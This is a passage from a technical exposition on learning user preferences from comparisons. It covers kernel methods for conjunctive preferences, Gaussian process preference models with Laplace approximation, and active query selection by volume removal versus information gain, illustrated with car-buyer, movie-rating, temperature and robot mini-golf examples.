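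Domshlak and Joachims write that this favours short descriptions, and so more general explanations of what the buyer said. That is true only if the λs fall quickly as the degree rises. With three attributes, λs of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give c = 1.11 for single values, 0.26 for pairs and 0.06 for triples, so single values are penalized least. If every λ is 1, c is 3, 8 and 6, so pairs are penalized least and single values most. Their experiments set the λs to 1 up to some degree and to 0 beyond it. At degree 5, c is 5, 52, 192, 264 and 120 for descriptions of one to five values, so a contribution from a four-value description is penalized about 50 times less than the same contribution from a single value.

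Short descriptions have another advantage that doesn't depend on the λs. If the buyer chooses a red car over a black one in ten different comparisons, a single weight on "red" can explain all ten answers, while descriptions that each fit only one car would need a separate weight for every answer.

### General statements as constraints

People don't only compare one car with another. They also say things like "in sports cars, I prefer red to black", which mentions two attributes and leaves out the rest. Domshlak and Joachims turn such a statement into a comparison between two partial descriptions, "red sports car" and "black sports car". A partial description gets an indicator vector like a car's, with zeros for every attribute it doesn't mention. Its utility is the sum of the weights of all the descriptions it contains. The statement therefore becomes

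w(sports) + w(red) + w(red sports) > w(sports) + w(black) + w(black sports)

The weight on "sports" cancels, leaving the constraint that w(red) + w(red sports) must exceed w(black) + w(black sports). This constraint has the same form as an ordinary comparison, so it goes into the same dual problem with the same kernel.

This makes it easy to combine a rule with an exception. Suppose the buyer doesn't compare any cars, but says "I prefer red to black" and "in minivans, I prefer black to red". For K = s + s², the matrix is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]], and the solution is α = 3/4 for the rule and 1/2 for the exception. The utilities of A, B, C and D are ½, −½, ½ and −½, the same as after the two comparisons between cars, even though the buyer never mentioned sports cars. A linear utility can't satisfy both statements, because they require opposite preferences between red and black.

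The constraint applies to the partial descriptions, not to every car that fits them. If transmission were a third attribute, a large negative weight on "red automatic sports car" could still rank a red automatic sports car below a black one. But when the buyer has said nothing about transmissions, the shortest w gives zero weight to every description that mentions them, so her preference for red carries over to all sports cars. She can add an exception later without contradicting what she said before.

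A statement with "or" produces several constraints. In "It matters more to me that the car is powerful or fast than that it has had no accident", "powerful or fast" covers three cases: powerful and fast, powerful but not fast, and fast but not powerful. Each must be preferred to "no accident", which makes three constraints. The number of constraints is the number of cases on one side times the number on the other. An "or" over ten attributes has 1,023 cases, but Domshlak and Joachims think people rarely make statements like that.

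A statement about a single kind of car, such as "I like ecologically friendly cars", becomes the constraint that the description's utility is above zero. Zero can serve as the neutral point because the method gives weight only to what the buyer has given it a reason to value. The method also accepts "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D", which becomes U(A) − U(B) > U(C) − U(D), a constraint that carries cardinal information.

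The meaning of a general statement is not obvious. Someone who prefers sports cars to red cars hasn't said what she thinks of red sports cars, which belong to both groups. The usual reading in philosophical logic compares sports cars that aren't red with red cars that aren't sports cars. Domshlak and Joachims (2007) point out in *Efficient and non-parametric reasoning over user preferences* that a designer who prefers this reading can rewrite the statement before turning it into constraints, without changing the rest of the method.

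### Tests on movie ratings

The original experiment used EachMovie, a collection of movie ratings on a six-point scale. Domshlak and Joachims took the 45 users with the most ratings, picked 500 of each user's ratings at random, and learned a separate utility function for each. The attributes were the movie's decade, whether it was still in theatres, and ten genres.

EachMovie contains no general statements, so the researchers created some. For each user, they trained a decision tree (a program that predicts using a series of yes-or-no tests) to tell which of two movies the user had rated higher. They turned its branches into rules and treated each rule as something the user had said. One rule was that the user prefers thrillers from the 1980s to horror movies that aren't classics.

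The error was the share of movie pairs that the learned utility put in the wrong order, leaving out pairs the user had rated equally. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. High-degree kernels reached about 0.27, and low-degree kernels did substantially worse once there were many statements. The full set of decision-tree rules had an error of 0.24 when judging pairs directly, but those rules don't have to form a consistent order. The kernel method turned them into one with little loss of accuracy. Solving the problem for 64 statements took less than 0.1 seconds.

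The advantage of high-degree kernels in this test shows that they can decode conjunctions, such as "thriller and from the 1980s", but it leaves open whether people's tastes in movies contain many such interactions. Each rule from a decision tree is a conjunction, and a high-degree kernel has a feature for exactly that conjunction. A tree would produce conjunctions even for a user whose true utility was linear, because it can't express anything else.

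The 2007 paper makes this clearer because it covers plain comparisons more fully. Domshlak and Joachims used the 50 most active users of EachMovie and of a second collection, MovieLens, and tried kernels of degree 1, 2, 5 and 9.

| Feedback | Which kernels did best | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 comparisons of random movie pairs | little difference; low degrees slightly ahead on EachMovie | higher than with general statements |
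| General statements from decision trees | degree 5 and above | about 0.28 on EachMovie and 0.26 on MovieLens |

Domshlak and Joachims considered two explanations for the first row. Either interactions between attributes hardly matter to a typical user, or 64 comparisons are too few to show which interactions matter. They concluded from the second row that interactions are very unlikely to matter so little. That conclusion seems too strong, given where the statements came from. Both explanations fit the data, and the heart transplant study in the previous section also found no sign that a linear utility was missing much.

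The general statements also had an unfair advantage over the comparisons. The decision tree learned from all the pairs among a user's 500 movies, more than 100,000 before ties are removed, and the researchers then scored the result on those same movies. They describe the task as communication more than prediction, since it tests how well the method recovers the order behind the statements. A person who can summarize her own taste as accurately as the decision tree did would get similar results, but no real people made statements in the experiment.

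A further test covered only the ten movies that the utility ranked highest, which is closer to what someone choosing a movie needs. The simulated user repeatedly marked the best movies in the current top ten, and the learner added comparisons between the marked and unmarked ones. Low-degree kernels again did slightly better, but the difference was often not significant. This kind of feedback can miss a whole group of good options. If a user likes both westerns and romances but the first list contains only a western, romances may never appear in the top ten for her to mark. A general statement lets her bring them up herself. General statements led to higher-rated top tens than comparisons did, and high-degree kernels had only a small, insignificant advantage over a linear utility.

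### Why representing an order is not the same as learning it

The theorem that every preference order is linear in the large space also means that the buyer's answers rule out very little. Suppose she has ranked ten cars out of a thousand, all with different descriptions. For every possible order of the other 990, some choice of weights produces that order and still agrees with all her answers, so we can't infer from her answers alone how she would rank the cars she hasn't seen. With a linear utility on a few features, her answers would rule out many of those orders.

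A kernel method makes predictions anyway, because it picks the shortest w. The quality of those predictions depends on whether the kernel's measure of similarity matches the buyer's. In *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms*, Khardon, Roth and Servedio (2011) study a kernel that weights all conjunctions equally, including the empty one. Its value for two options is 2 to the power of the number of attributes on which they agree. With 20 attributes, a car's similarity to itself is about a million. Its similarity to a car that agrees on 15 attributes is 32,768, about 3 per cent of that, and to one that agrees on 10 it is 0.1 per cent. A learner with this kernel can therefore fit every answer and still have almost no basis for predicting the utility of a car that differs in several attributes from all those it has seen.

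Khardon and Servedio (2005), in *Maximum Margin Algorithms with Boolean Kernels*, prove that this can ruin learning even when the correct rule is very simple. Each item has n yes-or-no features, and the learner must label it positive or negative, much like predicting which cars a buyer likes rather than which of two she prefers. The correct label depends only on the first feature, as if she liked every automatic car and no others. For any two items, the kernel counts the conjunctions of up to k features that are true of both.

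If k is a constant, the maximum-margin method learns the rule from a number of examples polynomial in n. But if k grows with n, however slowly, some source of examples will almost certainly leave the method with an error close to one half, which is no better than guessing. This is because an item with many features satisfies a vast number of conjunctions but shares only a small fraction of them with any other item. The method can fit each positive example using conjunctions that are true of hardly anything else in the data. A new positive item satisfies few of these, so its score falls below the threshold and the method labels it negative. Khardon and Servedio show the same for the standard polynomial kernel (x·x′)ᵏ.

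They constructed that source of examples to be difficult. When all combinations of features are equally likely, their proof requires k to grow somewhat faster than √n, and it guarantees only that the probability of failure is at least 0.028. These results don't predict what will happen with a dozen movie attributes, but they show that a method using a kernel rich enough to represent the right answer may fail to find it, even with perfectly consistent data.

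A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, has a similar problem. It starts with all weights at zero and, whenever it mislabels an example, adds that example's features to the weights or subtracts them. Khardon and colleagues consider a rule that labels an item positive only if it has all n features. On the original features, the perceptron learns this rule after a number of mistakes polynomial in n. They also construct a sequence of examples on which the perceptron makes at least e^(n/9600) mistakes when it uses a kernel over all conjunctions of features. This bound doesn't reach 1,000 until n is about 66,000, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in any real catalogue.

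The perceptron can run efficiently with a kernel over all 3ⁿ conjunctions, but it can be very slow to learn. Winnow, which multiplies and divides weights where the perceptron adds and subtracts, can learn quickly in the same space because its number of mistakes can grow with only the logarithm of the number of features. But Winnow's predictions don't depend on inner products alone, so the kernel trick doesn't apply. Khardon and colleagues prove that computing its predictions over all conjunctions is intractable under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They take their results as support for the common practice of using kernels of low degree.

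### Kernels compared with features added by hand

For the car buyer, one extra feature would have been enough. If the feature map includes the product of "sports car" and "red", then

U = 2 + 1 × (sports car) − 1 × (red) + 2 × (sports car and red)

gives A, B, C and D the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1. Red now lowers the utility of a minivan by 1 and raises the utility of a sports car by 1. The utility is linear in the new features, so all the methods of the previous section apply, including the cutting planes and the bounds on the number of questions. There is only one more weight to learn, and anyone can read what it means.

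This works if somebody knows that colour and type interact. Often nobody does, and the alternative is to add every interaction up to some length. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 800 descriptions of one or two values, which a computer can easily list. There are about 584,000 descriptions of up to five values and 3.5 billion of any length. A kernel covers all of them with only the computation needed for an inner product over 40 indicators.

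If the designer adds the kernel's features by hand, with the same scaling, the maximum-margin method returns exactly the same utility, so the choice between the two affects only computation. Listing the features takes more computation as descriptions get longer. With a kernel, the computation grows with the number of comparisons, because G has one entry for every pair of them, so 64 comparisons need 4,096 entries and 10,000 need 100 million. Using the utility is also slower with a kernel, because the method has to compare each new car with both options in every comparison that has a non-zero α.

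The kernel's weights are hard to read, but individual ones can be calculated. A description of k values contributes c(k) times a sum to the utility. The sum adds αᵢ for each comparison whose preferred option fits the description and subtracts αᵢ for each whose rejected option fits it. After the buyer's first two comparisons, "red sports car" fits only the preferred car in the first, so it contributes 2 × ¼ = ½. A website could use this to check whether it has understood a particular taste, but it would have to know which of the 3.5 billion descriptions to look up.

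## How does a Gaussian process keep track of doubt about a utility?

After the buyer's first two answers, A ≻ B and C ≻ D, the maximum-margin method gave the red sports car A and the black minivan C the same utility. It would have done the same if she had also compared A with C twenty times and chosen each car ten times. A single number per car cannot show that the learner has almost no evidence about A versus C in the first case, but good evidence that she likes them about equally in the second.

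A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives each utility an estimate and a variance. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) first showed how to learn a Gaussian process from comparisons.

### The kernel as a prior

The learner starts from a prior, a distribution over utility functions before the buyer has answered anything. In a Gaussian process, the utilities of any list of options have a joint normal distribution. The mean is usually zero, and the covariance between U(x) and U(x′) is the kernel value K(x, x′), so the similarity between two options determines how strongly their utilities vary together.

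With the previous section's kernel, K = s + s², every car's utility has a variance of 6. Cars that share one attribute have a covariance of 2, and cars that share none have a covariance of 0. Suppose we somehow learned that U(A) = 3. The expected utility of B, the other sports car, would rise from 0 to 3 × 2/6 = 1, and its variance would fall from 6 to 6 − 2²/6 = 5.33. C's expected utility and variance would stay the same because C shares neither type nor colour with A.

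For numerical features, a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two options can be before their utilities become nearly unrelated. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) model a person's preferences over home temperatures with ℓ = 1.5 °C. The utilities of 20 and 21 °C then have a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.41 for 20 and 18 °C and 0.004 for 20 and 25 °C.

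### What a comparison does to the prior

Imagine drawing a million utility functions from the prior. If the buyer prefers A to B and never makes mistakes, we can throw away every function with U(B) > U(A), and the remaining ones represent the posterior, the distribution after her answer. If she does make mistakes, we keep all the functions but weight each by the probability it gives to her answer. Under the probit model this means

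posterior(U) ∝ prior(U) × Φ(U(x₁) − U(x₁′)) × Φ(U(x₂) − U(x₂′)) × …

where xᵢ is again the chosen option and xᵢ′ the rejected one.

This posterior is not a normal distribution. Her answer makes it very unlikely that U(A) − U(B) is −3, but it hardly distinguishes a difference of 3 from one of 6, because Φ is close to 1 for both. So the distribution loses most of its left side and keeps its right tail. With many comparisons, turning the product into probabilities also requires an integral that has no simple formula.

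### The Laplace approximation

Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that matches it around its peak. The approximation takes three steps.

The learner first finds the mode, the most probable list of utilities u for the options that appear in the comparisons. It does this by minimizing

−Σ ln Φ(uᵢ − uᵢ′) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u

where uᵢ and uᵢ′ are the utilities of the chosen and rejected options, and K is the matrix of kernel values between all the options compared. The first term is large when the utilities predict the buyer's answers badly, and the second is large when they are improbable under the prior. Like the function for maximum likelihood, this one is convex.

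Next, the learner measures how sharply the function curves at the mode, since a sharper peak means less doubt. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term, the approximate covariance of the utilities is (K⁻¹ + H)⁻¹.

Finally, the learner can predict the utility of any car x, including one the buyer has never seen. If k lists the kernel values between x and the options she compared, and û is the mode, then

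mean = kᵀK⁻¹û

variance = K(x, x) − kᵀ(I + HK)⁻¹Hk

To predict a comparison, the learner divides the difference in mean utility by √(1 + v) and then applies Φ. Here v is the variance of the utility difference and 1 is the variance of the response noise, so more doubt about the difference moves the prediction closer to 50 per cent.

The table applies this to the buyer's answers, giving each mean and standard deviation.

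| Difference | Before any answer | After A ≻ B | After A ≻ B and C ≻ D |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(A) − U(B) | 0 ± 2.83 | 1.37 ± 1.60 | 1.06 ± 1.41 |
| U(C) − U(D) | 0 ± 2.83 | −0.68 ± 2.58 | 1.06 ± 1.41 |
| U(A) − U(C) | 0 ± 3.46 | 1.03 ± 2.99 | 0 ± 2.67 |

After the first answer, the predicted probability that the buyer also prefers red in minivans is only 60 per cent. Her second answer shows that she doesn't. The estimated difference between A and C is then zero, with a standard deviation of 2.67, not much below its initial value. If she had also compared A with C twenty times and split her choices evenly, the estimate would still be zero, but the standard deviation would be 0.28 (assuming independent answers).

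### How this relates to the maximum-margin method

At the mode, the utility is the same weighted sum of kernel values as in the previous section, with one αᵢ for each comparison.

The term ½uᵀK⁻¹u is half the squared length of the shortest weight vector that produces the utilities u, so both methods penalize the same quantity. But the maximum-margin method has no penalty for a comparison once the utility gap reaches 1, so many of its αᵢ are zero. The probit term −ln Φ is always positive, so every comparison has some influence, and the most surprising ones have the most.

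For the buyer's two answers, the mode has α = 0.265 for each and utilities of 0.53, −0.53, 0.53 and −0.53. The maximum-margin method gave α = 0.25 and utilities of ½, −½, ½ and −½. The pattern is the same, but the close match in size is a coincidence, because the mode's scale depends on the noise and the maximum-margin scale depends on the required margin.

If the buyer gave numerical ratings, the posterior mean would equal the estimate from kernel ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus the same penalty (*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, 2025). With comparisons, only the posterior mode matches a penalized estimate, because the posterior is skewed and its mean differs from its mode.

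Besides the variance, the Gaussian process provides a way to set the length-scale and the noise level. The learner picks the values that make the buyer's answers most probable when averaged over the prior. It can also fit a separate length-scale for each feature, and these length-scales show which features matter.

Chu and Ghahramani compared their Gaussian process method with a support vector machine that used the same type of kernel, on comparisons derived from five datasets with numerical targets, such as Boston house prices. The Gaussian process made significantly fewer errors on three of the five. On a dataset of computer processors, for example, it got 12.1 per cent of pairs wrong, against 15.3 per cent for the support vector machine. On 201 medical documents that experts had graded for relevance, the two were about equally accurate, but the support vector machine took much longer as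 the number of comparisons grew. The Gaussian process's computing time grows instead with the cube of the number of distinct options, which never exceeded 201 in this test.

### How accurate is the approximation?

With a single comparison, we can calculate the exact posterior and compare it with the Laplace approximation. After A ≻ B, the difference U(A) − U(B) has an exact mean of 2.13 and a standard deviation of 1.86, while the approximation gives 1.37 and 1.60. The exact probability that the buyer would choose A over B again is 85 per cent, while the approximation gives 77 per cent. The approximate values are too low because the approximation is centred on the posterior's peak and misses its long right tail.

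*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that the exact posterior under the probit model is a skew Gaussian process, a generalization of the Gaussian process that allows asymmetry. It also gives an example with 45 comparisons among 25 points where the posterior is still strongly skewed. In that example, both the Laplace approximation and a slower alternative, expectation propagation, give an inaccurate posterior.

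The exact posterior has a formula, but computing means and probabilities from it still requires random sampling. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a sampler that never discards a draw. It draws a new utility function from the prior, finds which mixtures of the new function and the current one satisfy all the constraints, and picks one of those mixtures at random. It can also handle answers such as "I can't tell them apart", which become the constraint that two utilities differ by no more than some threshold.

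Researchers disagree about how much the error matters. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, cite earlier work that found the Laplace approximation good enough for preference learning. *DT-PBO* (2025), on interpretable tree-based models of preferences, still uses it and leaves alternatives to future work. The error may do little harm when the goal is to choose the best car. In the one-comparison example, the exact means are all about 1.6 times the approximate ones, so the ranking is the same. The error can do more harm when the learner uses the size of its doubt to decide what to ask next.

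### Fixing one utility at zero

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the utilities, so part of each utility's variance is doubt about a constant added to all of them. No comparison can reduce this part. In the car example, the variance of the four cars' average utility is 2.5 both before the first answer and after a thousand answers.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, remove this doubt by picking an arbitrary option x̄ and setting its utility to zero. If K is a squared-exponential kernel, the new kernel is

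K₀(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − K(x, x̄)K(x̄, x′)

This is the covariance that remains after fixing U(x̄) = 0. The variance at x̄ is 1 − 1 = 0.

Setting U(x̄) to 0 doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent, because subtracting U(x̄) from any utility function leaves the preferences unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues write that it therefore adds no assumption, but it does change the prior a little. The prior variance of the difference in utility between x̄ and an option very unlike it drops from 2 to 1, while the variance of the difference between two other options, very unlike each other and x̄, stays at 2. So the choice of x̄ can affect the estimates when there are few answers. Using the covariance of U(x) − U(x̄) as the kernel would avoid this.

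### When to trust the doubt

The variance behaves as it should in Benavoli and Azzimonti's temperature example. They simulate a resident, Alice, with three favourite temperatures, one each for exercise, work and rest. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model is too uncertain to predict whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it predicts with near certainty that she does, although she has never compared the two directly.

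The variance is only as reliable as the response model. In another simulation, Benavoli and Azzimonti gave each temperature a single random disturbance, as a draught might, and then generated 80 comparisons from the disturbed utilities. A model that treated the errors as independent fitted the disturbances as real preferences, and its variance was far too small. A model with one shared error per temperature did much better. The buyer who misreads the price of car A would cause the same problem.

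The choice of kernel matters at least as much. Suppose the learner uses the linear kernel K = s for the buyer who likes red sports cars and black minivans. This kernel forces U(C) − U(D) to equal −(U(A) − U(B)), so one of her answers raises the estimate of U(A) − U(B) and the other lowers it. If she answers each question ten times and never changes her answer, the learner estimates both differences at zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.27. The posterior then indicates with high confidence that she doesn't care about colour, although she cares about it for both kinds of car. The posterior variance measures doubt only among the functions that the prior allows, and none of these fits her preferences.

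A poor length-scale has a milder version of this effect. If ℓ were 5 °C instead of 1.5 °C, the correlation between 20 °C and 25 °C would be 0.61 instead of 0.004, and the learner would treat answers about one temperature as good evidence about the other. It could then smooth over Alice's separate peaks. Fitting ℓ to the answers helps, but a few answers may fit very different values of ℓ.

### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

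Bıyık and colleagues applied the method to robots, where each option is a trajectory, meaning a complete movement of the robot. The user watches two trajectories and says which is better. A longer version of the work, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), compares a Gaussian process with a linear utility in three simulations. For both models, the questions were chosen to be as informative as possible, up to a limit of 200.

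| Simulated task | Features | Result when the true utility was linear |
|---|---|---|
| Driving near another car | 4 | linear model faster; Gaussian process caught up |
| Tossing a capsule into a basket | 2 | linear model faster; Gaussian process caught up |
| Swimming with a three-link robot | 10 | Gaussian process still behind after 200 questions |

When the true utility was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process generally learned better, and the linear model's results varied widely with how well a weighted sum fit the true utility. Each of these comparisons used only five random runs. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the result for the swimming robot to its ten features. They suggest a learner that keeps a probability that the utility is linear and updates it with each answer, but they did not build one.

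They then ran a study with people. A robot arm hit a golf ball towards eight targets, and each of ten users privately gave each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or even the locations of the targets. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features. Each user answered 15 questions for each of three learners, plus five random questions as a test. The robot then played the shot that each learner predicted would be best, and the user rated it from 1 to 9.

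| Learner | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear utility, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The linear utility did badly on the final shot because, unless a weight is exactly zero, its maximum is always at one of the four corners of the range of possible shots. The utility has the form w₁ × speed + w₂ × angle. If w₁ is positive, more speed is better at every angle, so the best shot uses the maximum speed; if w₁ is negative, it uses the minimum. The same goes for the angle. A user whose favourite target was in the middle could therefore never get the robot to aim at it, however many questions they answered.

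Bıyık and colleagues report that the Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. But the ten users answered only five test questions each, so accuracies of 0.74 and 0.62 mean 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The ratings are stronger evidence, because the gap is large and the shape of a linear utility explains it.

The task also meant that a linear utility on these two features was bound to do badly, because a weighted sum of speed and angle can't peak in the middle of the range. Adding the squares of speed and angle as features would have let it peak anywhere in the range with just two more weights, but the study did not include that baseline. The study shows that a Gaussian process can learn a utility with a peak in the middle from 15 answers without hand-designed features, which is useful, but it doesn't show that a Gaussian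 process learns better than a linear utility with sensible features.

Two features are also close to the easiest case. With a squared-exponential kernel, each answer gives information only about options near the ones compared, and the number of separate neighbourhoods grows rapidly with the number of features. To keep the computation manageable, Bıyık and colleagues assume few features, so someone still has to choose them. The computation also grows with the number of questions. Each question can introduce two new trajectories, so 200 questions can mean a 400 × 400 kernel matrix, and doubling the number of trajectories multiplies the computation by about eight. Approximations that summarize the data with a small set of representative points reduce this to roughly linear growth.

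### Borrowing from earlier users

So far each user has started from a prior that contains nothing about other people. Bonilla and colleagues learn a single Gaussian process over pairs of a user and an item, with the kernel

K((t, x), (t′, x′)) = K_user(t, t′) × K_item(x, x′)

where t and t′ describe two users, and x and x′ two items. If the similarity is 0.5 between two users and 0.8 between two items, then what the first user thinks of one item has a covariance of 0.4 with what the second user thinks of the other. A new user's utilities therefore start out closer to those of similar people, and her own answers then correct them. The learner fits both similarity functions to the comparisons of earlier users.

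Bonilla and colleagues tested this on the rankings that 5,000 people in Japan gave to ten types of sushi. The user features included age, gender and region, and the item features included price and how heavy the sushi tastes. The learner trained on only 50 earlier users at a time. Even after a few questions, its recommendations to new users were closer to their favourites than the recommendations of two other methods, which used no information from other people. Fitting the similarity functions to the earlier users' data also worked significantly better than using default values.

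The second result is better evidence that the fitted similarities help. The advantage over the other methods could come from sharing information between users or simply from using a Gaussian process, and Bonilla and colleagues did not test their method without the earlier users. The catalogue is also very small, with only ten items. Someone who answers without mistakes can find her favourite in nine comparisons by keeping the winner each time, so a more sophisticated method can save her only a few questions.

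Sharing also requires more computation, because the learner has to track a utility for every pair of user and item in the data. With fifty users and ten items, there are up to 500 utilities. With all 5,000 users, there would be up to 50,000, and the standard method would need about a million times as much computation. To keep the wait between questions short, Bonilla and colleagues fit the similarity functions in advance and do not refit them while a new user is answering.

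## How does the learner choose which comparison to ask for?

After the buyer has said that she prefers A to B and C to D, the learner can choose its next question from six pairs of cars. This is a learner-initiated query, unlike feedback that the user volunteers. The choice matters because a comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and a badly chosen comparison provides almost none.

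A learner that uses cutting planes chooses its questions on the assumption that the buyer never makes mistakes. When answers are noisy, the learner can instead score every pair and ask about the pair with the highest score.

### Volume removal

Suppose the learner has a probability distribution over the weights w. Let p_w be the probability that a buyer with weights w picks the first car, and let p be the average of p_w over the distribution. If she picks the first car, the learner multiplies the probability of each w by p_w. The total that remains is p, so her answer has removed a volume of 1 − p. If she picks the second car, it removes p. The expected volume removed is

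p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 1/2, when p = 1/2, so the learner asks the question whose answer it can least predict. If the buyer never errs, the answer rules out half of the set of possible weights.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that comparing an option with itself maximizes this criterion. Whatever the buyer's weights, she picks each of two identical cars half the time, so p = 1/2 and the score is at its maximum. Her answer removes half the volume, but it removes half from every w, so the relative probabilities of the weights stay the same and the learner learns nothing.

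Volume removal was nevertheless the standard method in robotics for some years. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that it worked because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a local optimum, which was a better question than the global optimum. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. For example, a robot that knows only that a user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second may ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

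### Information gain

The remedy is to measure how much the answer would reveal about the weights. This is the mutual information between the answer and w:

information gain = h(p) − average of h(p_w)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the buyer will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her weights, because she sometimes answers at random. A good question is therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the buyer to answer. For two identical cars, both terms are 1 and the gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

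Suppose the buyer who cares only about boot space and fuel economy has a weight on boot space of either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. She answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Cars (boot space, fuel economy) | Picks first car if t = 0.7 | Picks first car if t = 0.3 | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) or (5, 5) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
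| (6, 5) or (5, 6) | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| (9, 2) or (2, 9) | 94% | 6% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| (8, 8) or (2, 2) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.005 | 0 |

For the third pair, the utility gap is 2.8 in one direction or the other, so the buyer picks the car that suits her 94 per cent of the time. The learner can't predict her answer, so the first term is 1, and subtracting the second term, h(0.94) = 0.32, leaves 0.68 bits. The same calculation for the second pair gives 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. Volume removal scores the first three pairs equally, although the third is about 24 times as informative as the second. Both types of buyer find the last pair very easy, but they give the same answer.

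Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen linear utilities. Information gain led to faster learning on all four. Allowing an "about equal" answer improved volume removal, because comparing an option with itself is then no longer optimal, but volume removal still led to slower learning than information gain.

They also tested both methods on people. Fifteen people worked with two of the simulated tasks, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions. This is good evidence against volume removal, but the human study didn't include randomly chosen questions, so it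 doesn't show how much people gain from active learning itself.

### One question at a time

Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general, so these learners choose only the best next question. The 2019 paper claimed that this greedy approach is guaranteed to get close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık's thesis withdraws that claim for information gain, because the proof would require that a question never become more valuable after earlier questions are answered, whatever the answers were.

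A simple case shows how that can fail. Suppose a buyer wants either a sports car or a minivan, in either red or black, with all four combinations equally likely. If the learner asks about the colour of a type she doesn't want, she answers at random. Asking which colour of sports car she prefers therefore gives half a bit of information. Once the learner knows she wants a sports car, the same question gives a full bit.

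This also affects the stopping rule that Bıyık and colleagues propose. They give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when every question's penalty outweighs the information it would give. This rule can stop too early, and their proof that it is optimal treats later questions as if they were fixed in advance. Say that the penalty is 1.1 bits for asking the buyer which type she wants and 0.6 bits for each question about colour. Each penalty is 0.1 bits more than the information the question would give, so the learner stops immediately. But asking about type and then about the colour of that type would give 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.7. The rule is still a reasonable way to avoid asking people too many questions.

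### What changes with a kernelized utility

With a linear utility, the learner can draw a sample of weight vectors once and use it to score every pair. The score depends only on the difference vector, so two pairs with the same difference are equally informative. This isn't true for a kernelized utility, where a user's preference between red and black can depend on whether the car is a sports car or a minivan.

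A Gaussian process has no short list of weights to sample. For each pair, the learner needs the posterior means of both utilities, their variances and their covariance. Let m be the difference between the means, and let

v = Var U(x) + Var U(x′) − 2 Cov(U(x), U(x′))

The covariance matters because the learner can be very unsure about two utilities and still know the difference between them, if they rise and fall together. Under the probit model with noise variance 1, the information gain is approximately

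h(Φ(m/√(1 + v))) − √(c/(c + 2v)) × exp(−m²/(c + 2v)), with c = π ln 2 ≈ 2.18

Bıyık derives a formula of this form, but in the printed version the noise variance in the first term is twice that in the second.

The table applies it to the posterior from the previous section, after A ≻ B and C ≻ D. The last column gives the expected utility of the better car in the pair.

| Next question | Difference in utility | Information gain (bits) | Expected utility of the better car |
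|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0 ± 2.67 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| B or D | 0 ± 2.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| A or D | 1.06 ± 2.61 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| C or B | 1.06 ± 2.61 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| A or B again | 1.06 ± 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| C or D again | 1.06 ± 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The learner gains the most information by asking the buyer to compare a sports car with a minivan, which she hasn't done yet. Repeating an old question still provides about a third of a bit, because her first answer might have been a mistake.

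The learner can easily check six pairs, but a catalogue of 1,000 cars has 499,500. If the options vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, the learner has to search for the pair with the highest score. The score can have many local peaks, so there is no guarantee of finding the highest one. Bıyık avoids this search in most of the experiments by scoring a large fixed set of random pairs. An earlier study in the thesis used volume removal with a continuous search. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

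The effort can be worthwhile: in the mini-golf study, a Gaussian process predicted people's answers better with chosen questions than with random ones.

### Learning the whole utility or finding one good option

Information gain rates "A or C?" and "B or D?" as equally good questions, even though A and C are the buyer's likely favourites and she has already rejected B and D. If she only wants to buy one car, there is little point in finding out which rejected car is worse.

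The last column of the table does distinguish them. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, call this criterion the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(x, x′) = E[max(U(x), U(x′))]

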